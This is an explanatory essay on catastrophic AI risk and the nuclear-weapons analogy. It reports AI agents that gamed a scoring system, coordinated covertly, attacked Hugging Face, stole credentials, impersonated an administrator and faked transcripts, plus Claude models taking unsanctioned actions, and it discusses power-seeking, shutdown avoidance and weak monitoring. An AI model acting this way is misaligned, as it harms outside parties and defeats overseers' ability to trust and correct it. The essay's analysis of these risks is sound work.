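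Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Few organisations can work at that speed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found, and VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Even with a large number of break-ins, an attacker would still have to bring down essential services in many places at once, and keep them down, to cause a catastrophe.

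Many experts worry more about biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new disease that fast. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biological work, and that it has blocked possible attempts to misuse them for bioweapons. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record, so he had some reason to stress the danger. A model can also explain a laboratory procedure without being able to carry it out, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

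AI companies try to block dangerous requests with classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A classifier can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security professionals, describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers that the company had overlooked. That doesn't mean anyone exploited the gap. These safeguards also work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or take the model back.

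### The argument for loss of control

Misuse requires a person with terrible aims. Loss of control could happen even if everyone involved meant well:

1. Developers build AI that is far more capable than people.
2. Training gives it goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Those goals are lasting and ambitious enough that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would serve them. *(Weakest link)*
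4. People don't notice in time, or can't agree to stop it.
5. The AI wins the resulting conflict.

In this argument, a "goal" is just an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, so a machine can have one without having desires. A chess program protects its queen because it picks moves that lead to winning, and losing the queen makes winning harder. This is the usual reply to a common first objection, that a machine doesn't want anything. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, argued something similar in early 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that his old objections were the kind that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes.

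Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that training rewards behaviour, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness, which helped their ancestors find food rich in energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable AI to satisfy its goals in ways just as far from what its developers intended.

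A smarter-than-human AI would not have to hate people to kill them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

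The third step has some mathematics behind it. Suppose that switching an AI off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it reach any of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, being off will come top only one time in ten, so the AI does better by staying on 90% of the time. With *n* outcomes available to a running AI, the figure is

n / (n + 1)

The more an AI could do if it kept running, the fewer goals it could best achieve by shutting down. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Money, computing power and access are useful for much the same reason, because they keep more outcomes within reach.

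But the third step seems the weakest, because training doesn't produce goals at random. Developers favour models that stop when told to, and an AI that aims only to finish a report by five o'clock has little reason to take over a power station. Supporters of the argument would reply that customers will pay most for agents that pursue large aims for months and keep going when they meet an obstacle, so commercial pressure pushes developers towards the goals that cause trouble.

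### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun denies that intelligence brings a drive for self-preservation. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution rewarded those drives, and that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. LeCun also often says that the smartest people are rarely the ones who seek power.

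In a well-known reply, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even without an instinct to survive. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine such an objective without adding others to restrain it, and that they could correct their mistakes as they went.

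Russell seems to be right that no instinct is necessary. The remaining disagreement is about engineering. LeCun wants to build machines that plan towards objectives people have written down, including safety rules. A large language model's objectives instead emerge from training, and developers learn what they are by watching what the model does. LeCun's reassurance therefore applies better to the systems he hopes to build than to the ones companies are selling.

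### Could an AI win?

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, thinks a superintelligent AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing his essay for *TIME*). He thinks all four are very close to what companies deliberately train for.

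An AI in conflict with humanity would start at a serious disadvantage because it depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews. Killing the people who run them would also shut down the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a clever enough system would see this and stay helpful until it had replaced those people with machines. That is hard to disprove, because an AI that is helpful only while it waits looks the same as one that is simply helpful. But their answer implies that the danger would take time to develop, and people could use that time if they knew what to look for.

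A deeper disagreement is about whether developers can learn from weaker systems. Companies hope to fix problems in today's models and carry the fixes over to the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the fixes have to work on the first AI that could defeat humanity, and no test on a weaker one can confirm that they will. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as one of its limitations, that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

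### Giving control away

Nobody has to lose a fight for people to end up without control. They could also give it up in small steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at making decisions.
2. Firms, governments and individuals that rely on it get ahead of those that don't.
3. People lose the ability to check its decisions, and fail to take them back while they still can. *(Weakest link)*
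4. Institutions no longer need people's work, taxes or consent, and stop serving them.

Suppose a bank lets AI approve its loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Other banks follow. Regulators can't examine that many decisions, so they use AI too, and courts come to rely on AI summaries of the resulting disputes. Each choice is sensible, but after twenty years nobody in the country may be able to explain who gets a loan or why.

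Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep workers reasonably healthy, educated and content, whereas some governments funded by oil have been able to neglect them. If AI did most of the work, many more governments might be able to do the same. Firms would also need fewer employees and possibly fewer human customers.

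An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that it could be more likely than not that humanity loses all power and goes extinct, whether quickly or gradually, and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The essay seems too confident about the gradual version. People who lose economic power still have votes, property and courts for some time, and they tend to complain when a service stops working for them. Even in the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, workers earn 45% of national income, so the economy would still depend heavily on them. The best reason to doubt that people would take decisions back from AI is competition, because a country that did so might fall behind one that didn't.

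A small group could also end up in control. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and these people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. They also worry that someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which would then be present in every office and army that used them.

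Better alignment would not prevent a coup of this kind and might even help the plotters, who need AI that does exactly what they want. Anyone worried about both misaligned AI and coups therefore has to ask whom an AI should obey and when it should refuse. For now, plotters would lack machines that can do most of what soldiers and police do. They would also face rivals with their own AI, unless one group had moved far ahead of everyone else.

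### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about loss of control comes from the summer of 2026. On 8 July OpenAI started a security test with tens of thousands of AI agents. Each had to work alone, break into a piece of software through a particular flaw, and bring back a "flag", data proving that it had succeeded. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity in a shared system for installing software, and began using that system to post messages to one another.

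METR sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scoring system would check their records to determine how they had got the flags. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never put in place.

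About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked, while stealing answers seems to have mattered less. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they treated it as useful to the group. At least one refused and called the activity malicious, according to a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

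These findings support the claim that training can produce goals nobody intended. OpenAI wanted agents that could find security flaws, but the ones it got would do almost anything for a passing score. OpenAI called the main model involved a "highly-persistent internal model". The agents also gathered resources that would help, including stolen credentials, administrator access and time on a computer belonging to an outside company's customer.

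The agents showed much less sign of self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, because the results would help the others. When many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, activity dropped. LeCun could reasonably cite this in support of his view. However, an agent that already thought its task was impossible had little reason to protect its run, and by Russell's argument, an AI will protect its goal whether or not it survives.

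Some agents tampered with the records that investigators later relied on. Wijk and colleagues found faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to tamper, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But the same technique would work on people, and larger fakes would have been harder to find.

The inquiry had other limits. The investigators had so much text to review that they had to leave much of the reading to AI, which was often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and one LessWrong reader objected that an air-crash investigator would never accept such terms. The investigators also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is what one would most like to know. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators,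 wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she personally saw the attack as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Other incidents, and the word "rogue"

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has caused trouble. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested it with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines what happened.

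Claude models broke into real systems in four other incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that incidents of this kind were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but it later backed away from that position. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

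The rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts is tiny partly because the model had no chance to break into anything in most of them. The rate of nine in 43, about one in five, is far too high for ordinary use because it comes from a test designed to push a model towards hacking. How often an agent misbehaves evidently depends a great deal on its task and on what it can access.

Moody (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, objects to saying that these agents went "rogue" because he thinks this treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. One of his own examples shows why the word is tempting. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and they made an account that seemed to belong to its administrator by replacing one Latin letter in the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody is right that nobody needs to imagine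 a rebellious mind behind this, but it was still a problem for the wiki's real administrator.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes incidents more usefully by placing each on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits and one for how deceptive it was. Measured this way, the 2026 incidents already include weak versions of all four skills on Irving's list. Agents hacked, coordinated and hid what they had done in July, and in the British tests they invented human identities to trick people. None came close to using these skills well enough to threaten a country, let alone humanity.

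### Why METR thought the risk was low

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. It argues that the risk is low because the models probably can't do much harm in secret, they probably don't have severe hidden flaws, and monitoring would probably catch any harm they did.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples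 that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

This is reassuring about July 2026 but rather worrying about later models, because safety that depends on a model lacking an ability ends once models gain it. Anthropic released more capable models in November. The October review was fairly light and based entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

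METR had much more access when it reviewed a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What a 10% or 50% chance means

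Individual estimates of the danger differ enormously:

| Who | What they are estimating | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| LeCun | AI wipes out humanity | Below 0.01% |

The figures for Amodei, Hinton and Hubinger are from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton has given estimates as high as 50% on other occasions. Amodei's estimate is not directly comparable with the rest because it is for things going very badly, which could happen without killing anyone.

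Some of the spread comes from multiplying, as with an agent's errors over a long task. The loss-of-control argument has five steps, each depending on the ones before it, and modest differences at each step produce very different totals:

| Average chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 87% | 50% |
| 63% | 10% |
| 16% | 0.01% |

Someone with Irving's estimate and someone with Hubinger's could therefore agree about most of the argument. LeCun's estimate could come from doubting every step or from considering one step almost impossible, and he does reject the third. Other people's estimates also include misuse and the gradual loss of power. If those two and loss of control each had an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 27%.

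The estimates also depend on what people assume will happen first. Suppose two experts agree that there is a 50% chance of someone building superintelligence within ten years, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. One could report 20%, assuming it is built, while the other reports 10%, allowing for the chance that it isn't. Paul Christiano, for example, expects people to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment".

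All of these numbers are estimates, because there are no earlier superintelligences to count the way an insurer counts house fires. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. So two experts with different estimates can study the same incidents without either changing their estimate.

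Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, uses his 50% to show that several basic debates about AI are still open, not as a precise estimate. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. The number is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but open questions alone don't imply a 50% chance. Someone equally unsure about each of the five steps might give each a 50% chance, which would make the chance of all five about 3%.

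Rough numbers can still guide a decision. Gowers calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average, since there are more than eight billion people. But anyone can invent a small probability to justify a favourite project, and nobody knows how to measure a cut of 0.1 points. The argument is stronger when the danger is large. Axios notes that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A passenger would refuse to board at a risk of either 10% or 50%, so the difference between those estimates hardly matters, but it matters a great deal whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%.

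## In what ways is advanced AI like nuclear weapons?

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside other "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

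The signatories put AI on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, but they didn't claim that the two were equally likely or that AI worked like a bomb. Elon Musk has gone further, saying that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (quoted in Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). Christopher Nolan, who directed the film *Oppenheimer*, has said that AI researchers call the present an "Oppenheimer moment" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*). J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

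American officials have used the comparison to argue for developing AI faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the nuclear analogy has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI.

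Bengio made the comparison more cautiously in September 2026. He told the news agency AFP that controlling AI was "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Four days later the Norwegian technology site Digi.no ran the story under the headline *KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* (2026), or "AI is like nuclear weapons". The headline turned his remark about diplomacy into one about the technology. Bengio addressed the UN Security Council that week and, according to his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, asked governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, all of which are peaceful industries.

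### Four claims in one

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons may be making any of these claims:

- AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war.
- The scientists who created it are alarmed by their own work.
- Countries are racing to get it first.
- It needs international control.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. International control might make sense even if AI were much less dangerous than a nuclear bomb, since countries already agree on rules for shipping and air travel. Scientists who are alarmed can also be wrong. Bengio's remark to AFP supports only the claim about international control, although he also believes AI could destroy humanity.

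Academics mostly use the comparison to look for policies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. A policy can be worth copying even if the two technologies have little else in common.

### The Manhattan Project

The US government owned the project that built the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it in secret from 1942, and at its peak it employed more than 120,000 people. Private firms built and operated many of the plants, but the government owned the uranium and plutonium they produced. The chemical company DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

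By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic now takes in about that much revenue in six months. The American economy was much smaller in 1945, so the project took a little under 1% of a year's national output, which would be around $280 billion today. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over several years.

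Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI are older than ChatGPT. Martin and Halina mention one in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, from a former official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had just announced that it would invest $2 billion in AI over five years. The original project cost the same number of dollars, but after inflation DARPA's investment was worth less than a tenth as much. The need for money was a good reason to want such a project then, but it is a poor one now that private companies are spending so much. A government project would now mainly add state ownership and secrecy.

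The American bomb project began as a race against Germany. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and in 1939 he helped write the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. By 1942, Germany had given up hope of building a bomb in time for the war. Allied investigators found evidence of this in late 1944, but the American project continued at full speed. Historians usually name Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Los Alamos laboratory on moral grounds.

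A race can therefore outlast the reason for starting it. Bengio told the Security Council that the AI race "is not a law of nature" but the result of companies' choices. Such races can still be real, however. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who is racing to build it. The US government worries most about China, but OpenAI's closest rival is Anthropic. Both are American companies, and one national law could slow both. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), two nuclear policy specialists argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. This seems right, at least for the competition between American companies.

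### Scientists alarmed by their own work

Several of the people who built the bomb tried to limit its use. In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago, led by James Franck, sent the government a report warning that America could not keep its monopoly for long. They wrote that if America used the bomb on Japan without warning, it would start an arms race and lose the trust it needed for an agreement on international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from other countries.

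A panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, replied within days that it could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war. On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard finished a petition signed by 70 scientists. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms for surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition never reached him, and three weeks later a bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

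The comparison is closest in the reasons people give for building the technology. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the scientists' reasons for continuing and found them eerily similar to the arguments of today's AI developers. Szilard, for example, helped start the project because he feared a worse government would build the bomb first, which is close to Amodei's reason for building AI. He later pleaded with his own government for restraint.

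Tallarita concludes that people are extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is possible. The history he cites supports this less than he suggests, because it is about people who were at war and did build the weapon. Sweden, by contrast, abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built.

The scientists of 1945 also had a different objection. Franck and Szilard wanted to restrict the use of a bomb that already existed, and a bomb in storage does little harm. AI developers can't separate building from using as clearly. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. Coxon and others therefore object to how companies are developing AI, as well as to what customers might do with it.

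Another difference is that Franck's colleagues all agreed about what the weapon was, and after the first test nobody could doubt that it worked. AI researchers still disagree about whether current methods can produce superintelligence, so their alarm is weaker evidence of danger than physicists' alarm was in 1945. Their position resembles that of physicists in 1933, when Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction and Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine".

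### Could the first bomb have set fire to the sky?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could accidentally end life on Earth. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb heated it enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the air around them until the whole atmosphere burned.

His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. The best-known written version, which Teller and two others completed in 1946, works by comparing two quantities at each temperature *T*. One is *G*, the rate at which fusion would release energy. The other is *L*, the rate at which hot air loses energy as radiation. The fire can spread only if

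G(T) > L(T)

Nobody knew *G* exactly, so the physicists assumed a fusion rate that was probably much too high. They found that *L* was still larger than *G* at every temperature, so the fire would go out. They also wrote, a year after the first test, that further work on the question was highly desirable.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the planet had been above about three in a million. Bethe thought it absurd to give odds for something he considered impossible. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

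No comparable calculation exists for AI. The question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere involved one mechanism and two quantities, and physicists understood both quantities well enough to set limits on them. An AI catastrophe could happen in several different ways, and nobody knows how to measure the most important quantities, such as how strongly a model would resist correction. The result would also depend on how people responded, which physicists didn't have to predict in the atmosphere calculation.

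Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has come closest to calculating the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. In 2025 he urged AI companies to calculate this chance, which he called the "Compton constant", before they built one. He and three colleagues had tested how well a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one in four games, measuring the gap in ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger side would normally score about 91%, supervision worked about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% of the time in each of the others. These measurements are useful, but a curve fitted to games between existing models doesn't set a limit on what a much more capable model could do.

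METR's October judgement about Anthropic's models is closer to the 1946 calculation. Its reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, much as Teller and his colleagues had found that fusion couldn't release enough heat. But unlike the atmosphere, the models keep changing, so someone has to redo METR's assessment for every new generation.

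A calculation can be wrong even when the physics behind it is good. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because a form of lithium that they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. A safety calculation for AI would have to rely on a much weaker science than nuclear physics.

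### Feature by feature

Klyman and Piliero's chart lists ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and they consider the differences more important. A single difference could outweigh several similarities, so asking which technology each feature would make easier to control is more useful than counting features.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Easier to control |
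|---|---|---|---|
| How it does harm | Blast, heat and radiation, mostly at once | Through computers and people, over minutes or decades | Depends on the speed |
| Peaceful uses | Power stations and medicine, but almost none for the bombs | Most current uses | Nuclear |
| Scarce materials | Uranium or plutonium for every bomb | Advanced chips, which are reusable | Nuclear |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material and factory work | Anyone with the file can copy it | Nuclear |
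| Visibility | Explosions leave traces around the world | Superintelligence might give no clear signal | Nuclear |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Unclear |
| Understanding | Physicists can predict what a design will do | Developers find out by testing | Nuclear |
| Acting on its own | No | Yes, to a growing extent | Nuclear |

Most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons would make a dangerous AI harder to control than a bomb, so they aren't reassuring, although people sometimes cite them to reassure others.

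The best reason for comfort is that harm from AI may be slower than harm from nuclear weapons. Gibbons notes that the heads of AI companies aren't launching weapons that could kill huge numbers of people in half an hour. The harm would come later, when people misused models or the models did something nobody wanted. A slow disaster gives people time to respond, though they may spend much of that time arguing about whether it is happening.

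AI's peaceful uses make it harder to restrict. Klyman and Piliero argue that a country can run nuclear power stations without making material fit for a bomb, whereas a model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear boundary is blurrier than they suggest. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But inspectors can at least measure how much of the uranium is the form that splits easily. Fuel for most power stations contains 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. There is no similar measurement for telling a peaceful model from a dangerous one.

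The need for scarce materials is the best physical similarity. Just as few countries can produce bomb material, few have the chips to train the most capable models, and Klyman and Piliero put the American and Chinese share of the world's computing power in 2024 at more than two-thirds. The similarity weakens once someone has trained a model. The plutonium core of the first test bomb weighed about 6 kilograms, and a second bomb needed another core. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in a terabyte. Over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second, sending a copy takes

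8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. The leading American companies keep their best weights secret, so a thief would have to steal them first. Running thousands of copies would still require a data centre. Chips therefore limit how much AI someone can use, but they can't stop a finished model from spreading.

The United States discovered the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 when weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive dust, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Even then, some officials refused to believe it. No filter could detect the first superintelligence, and although a satellite can find a large data centre and estimate its power use, it can't show what the computers are doing. The institute expects people to take a long time to agree that a superintelligence exists at all.

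Ownership is harder to judge. Private firms built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Governments can regulate companies more easily than they can regulate one another, but companies also have shareholders to please. Gibbons finds one real similarity, which is that an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

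Physicists understood the uranium bomb far better than AI companies understand their models. They were confident enough to drop it on Hiroshima without first testing the complete weapon. The test in New Mexico was of the more complicated plutonium design. No AI company could predict a new model's abilities that confidently, which is what Pachocki means when he calls AI "grown more than designed".

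The largest difference between advanced AI and nuclear weapons is that an AI can act on its own. The Modern War Institute observes that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit its makers. This difference matters fairly little to someone worried about misuse, because a person still chooses the target, but it removes most of the comparison's value for someone worried about loss of control.

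### Nuclear winter, and other objections

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, and think people have chosen the wrong nuclear comparison. Their essay, *Today's AI Threat*, came from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford. It appeared in 2024 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945.

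A nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and people starve even in countries that were not bombed. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI could disrupt the world's systems in a similarly uncertain and complicated way. They already saw this starting with AI-written disinformation, polarising algorithms and fake images. They also worry that picturing AI as a sudden apocalypse encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

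The gradual loss of human control over AI resembles nuclear winter much more than it resembles a bomb, because no single decision in that process looks like a disaster. The comparison to nuclear winter fits an engineered pandemic less well, because one release by one group could start one. Nuclear winter could also kill more people than the bombs themselves. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly, and that more than five billion could starve afterwards.

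Other critics reject any nuclear comparison as a basis for policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is too different from nuclear technology because it is general-purpose. This is a good objection to plans to keep most people from using AI, since more than a billion people already do. It is a weaker objection to limits on the few companies that train the most powerful models, because most users would never notice the limits.

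Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, objects to a different part of the analogy, the idea that a balance of power between countries will bring stability. Watts Up With That?'s *Infinite Friction* (2026) makes the same case against a "static" balance modeled on Cold War doctrine. Nuclear rivals can reach a plateau, because a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads. Klyman and Piliero likewise list advantages that don't plateau as a feature unique to AI. This is a good reason to doubt that AI rivals would settle into a stalemate, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and a race without a plateau would, if anything, be harder to stop.

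According to Digi.no, the linguist Emily Bender sees the warnings as part of a pattern of baseless claims about power that divert attention from harms AI companies already cause. Her objection has less force against Bengio, who has no large AI company to promote.

Defenders of the analogy usually rely on political similarities more than physical ones. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, prefers the nuclear comparison to the usual ones with electricity or the Industrial Revolution. He points to a shared need for coordination and to early years of brinkmanship, speculation and inadequate institutions. The West Point essay criticizes the analogy but also calls it partly useful, because nuclear strategists have thought harder than people in any other field about how rivals can live with a technology that could destroy them both.

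These arguments are mostly compatible. Critics of the comparison are mostly right that AI is a very different kind of object from a nuclear weapon, and defenders are right that governments in 2026 face some of the same difficulties as governments in 1945. But similar difficulties don't make the technologies alike, so it is a mistake to assume, for example, that a method for counting warheads will work on software.

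### Electricity, social media and biotechnology

Klyman and Piliero cite Cambridge researchers who collected 55 analogies for AI. The choice of analogy matters because each suggests a different response and, above all, a different view of whether society can safely make mistakes and learn from them.

People who expect AI to change society slowly, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, prefer to compare it to electricity. The comparison reflects AI's wide range of uses and the decades that firms may need to reorganise around it. It also suggests that AI accidents will be survivable, since early wiring burned down many buildings and cities responded with safety codes. But unlike electricity, AI could try to get around its safeguards and design its own successors.

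Social media is the closest match for how AI reached the public. Private companies released it to billions of people before anyone knew the effects, and researchers still argue about how much harm it has done. In a small example of misalignment, companies trained their systems to show people whatever held their attention and often ended up promoting outrage, which few had intended. The comparison is useful for thinking about chatbots and children but is a poor guide to cyberattacks, because a program that ranks posts can't break into a computer.

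Biotechnology has more in common with the dangers that Bengio and Amodei describe. The same knowledge can produce a vaccine or a weapon. A virus copies itself, spreads across borders and can escape from people who meant no harm. The influenza pandemic of 1977 probably began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing one of the field's safeguards by requiring AI companies to assess a model's risks in a secure facility before release, much as laboratories do for research that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

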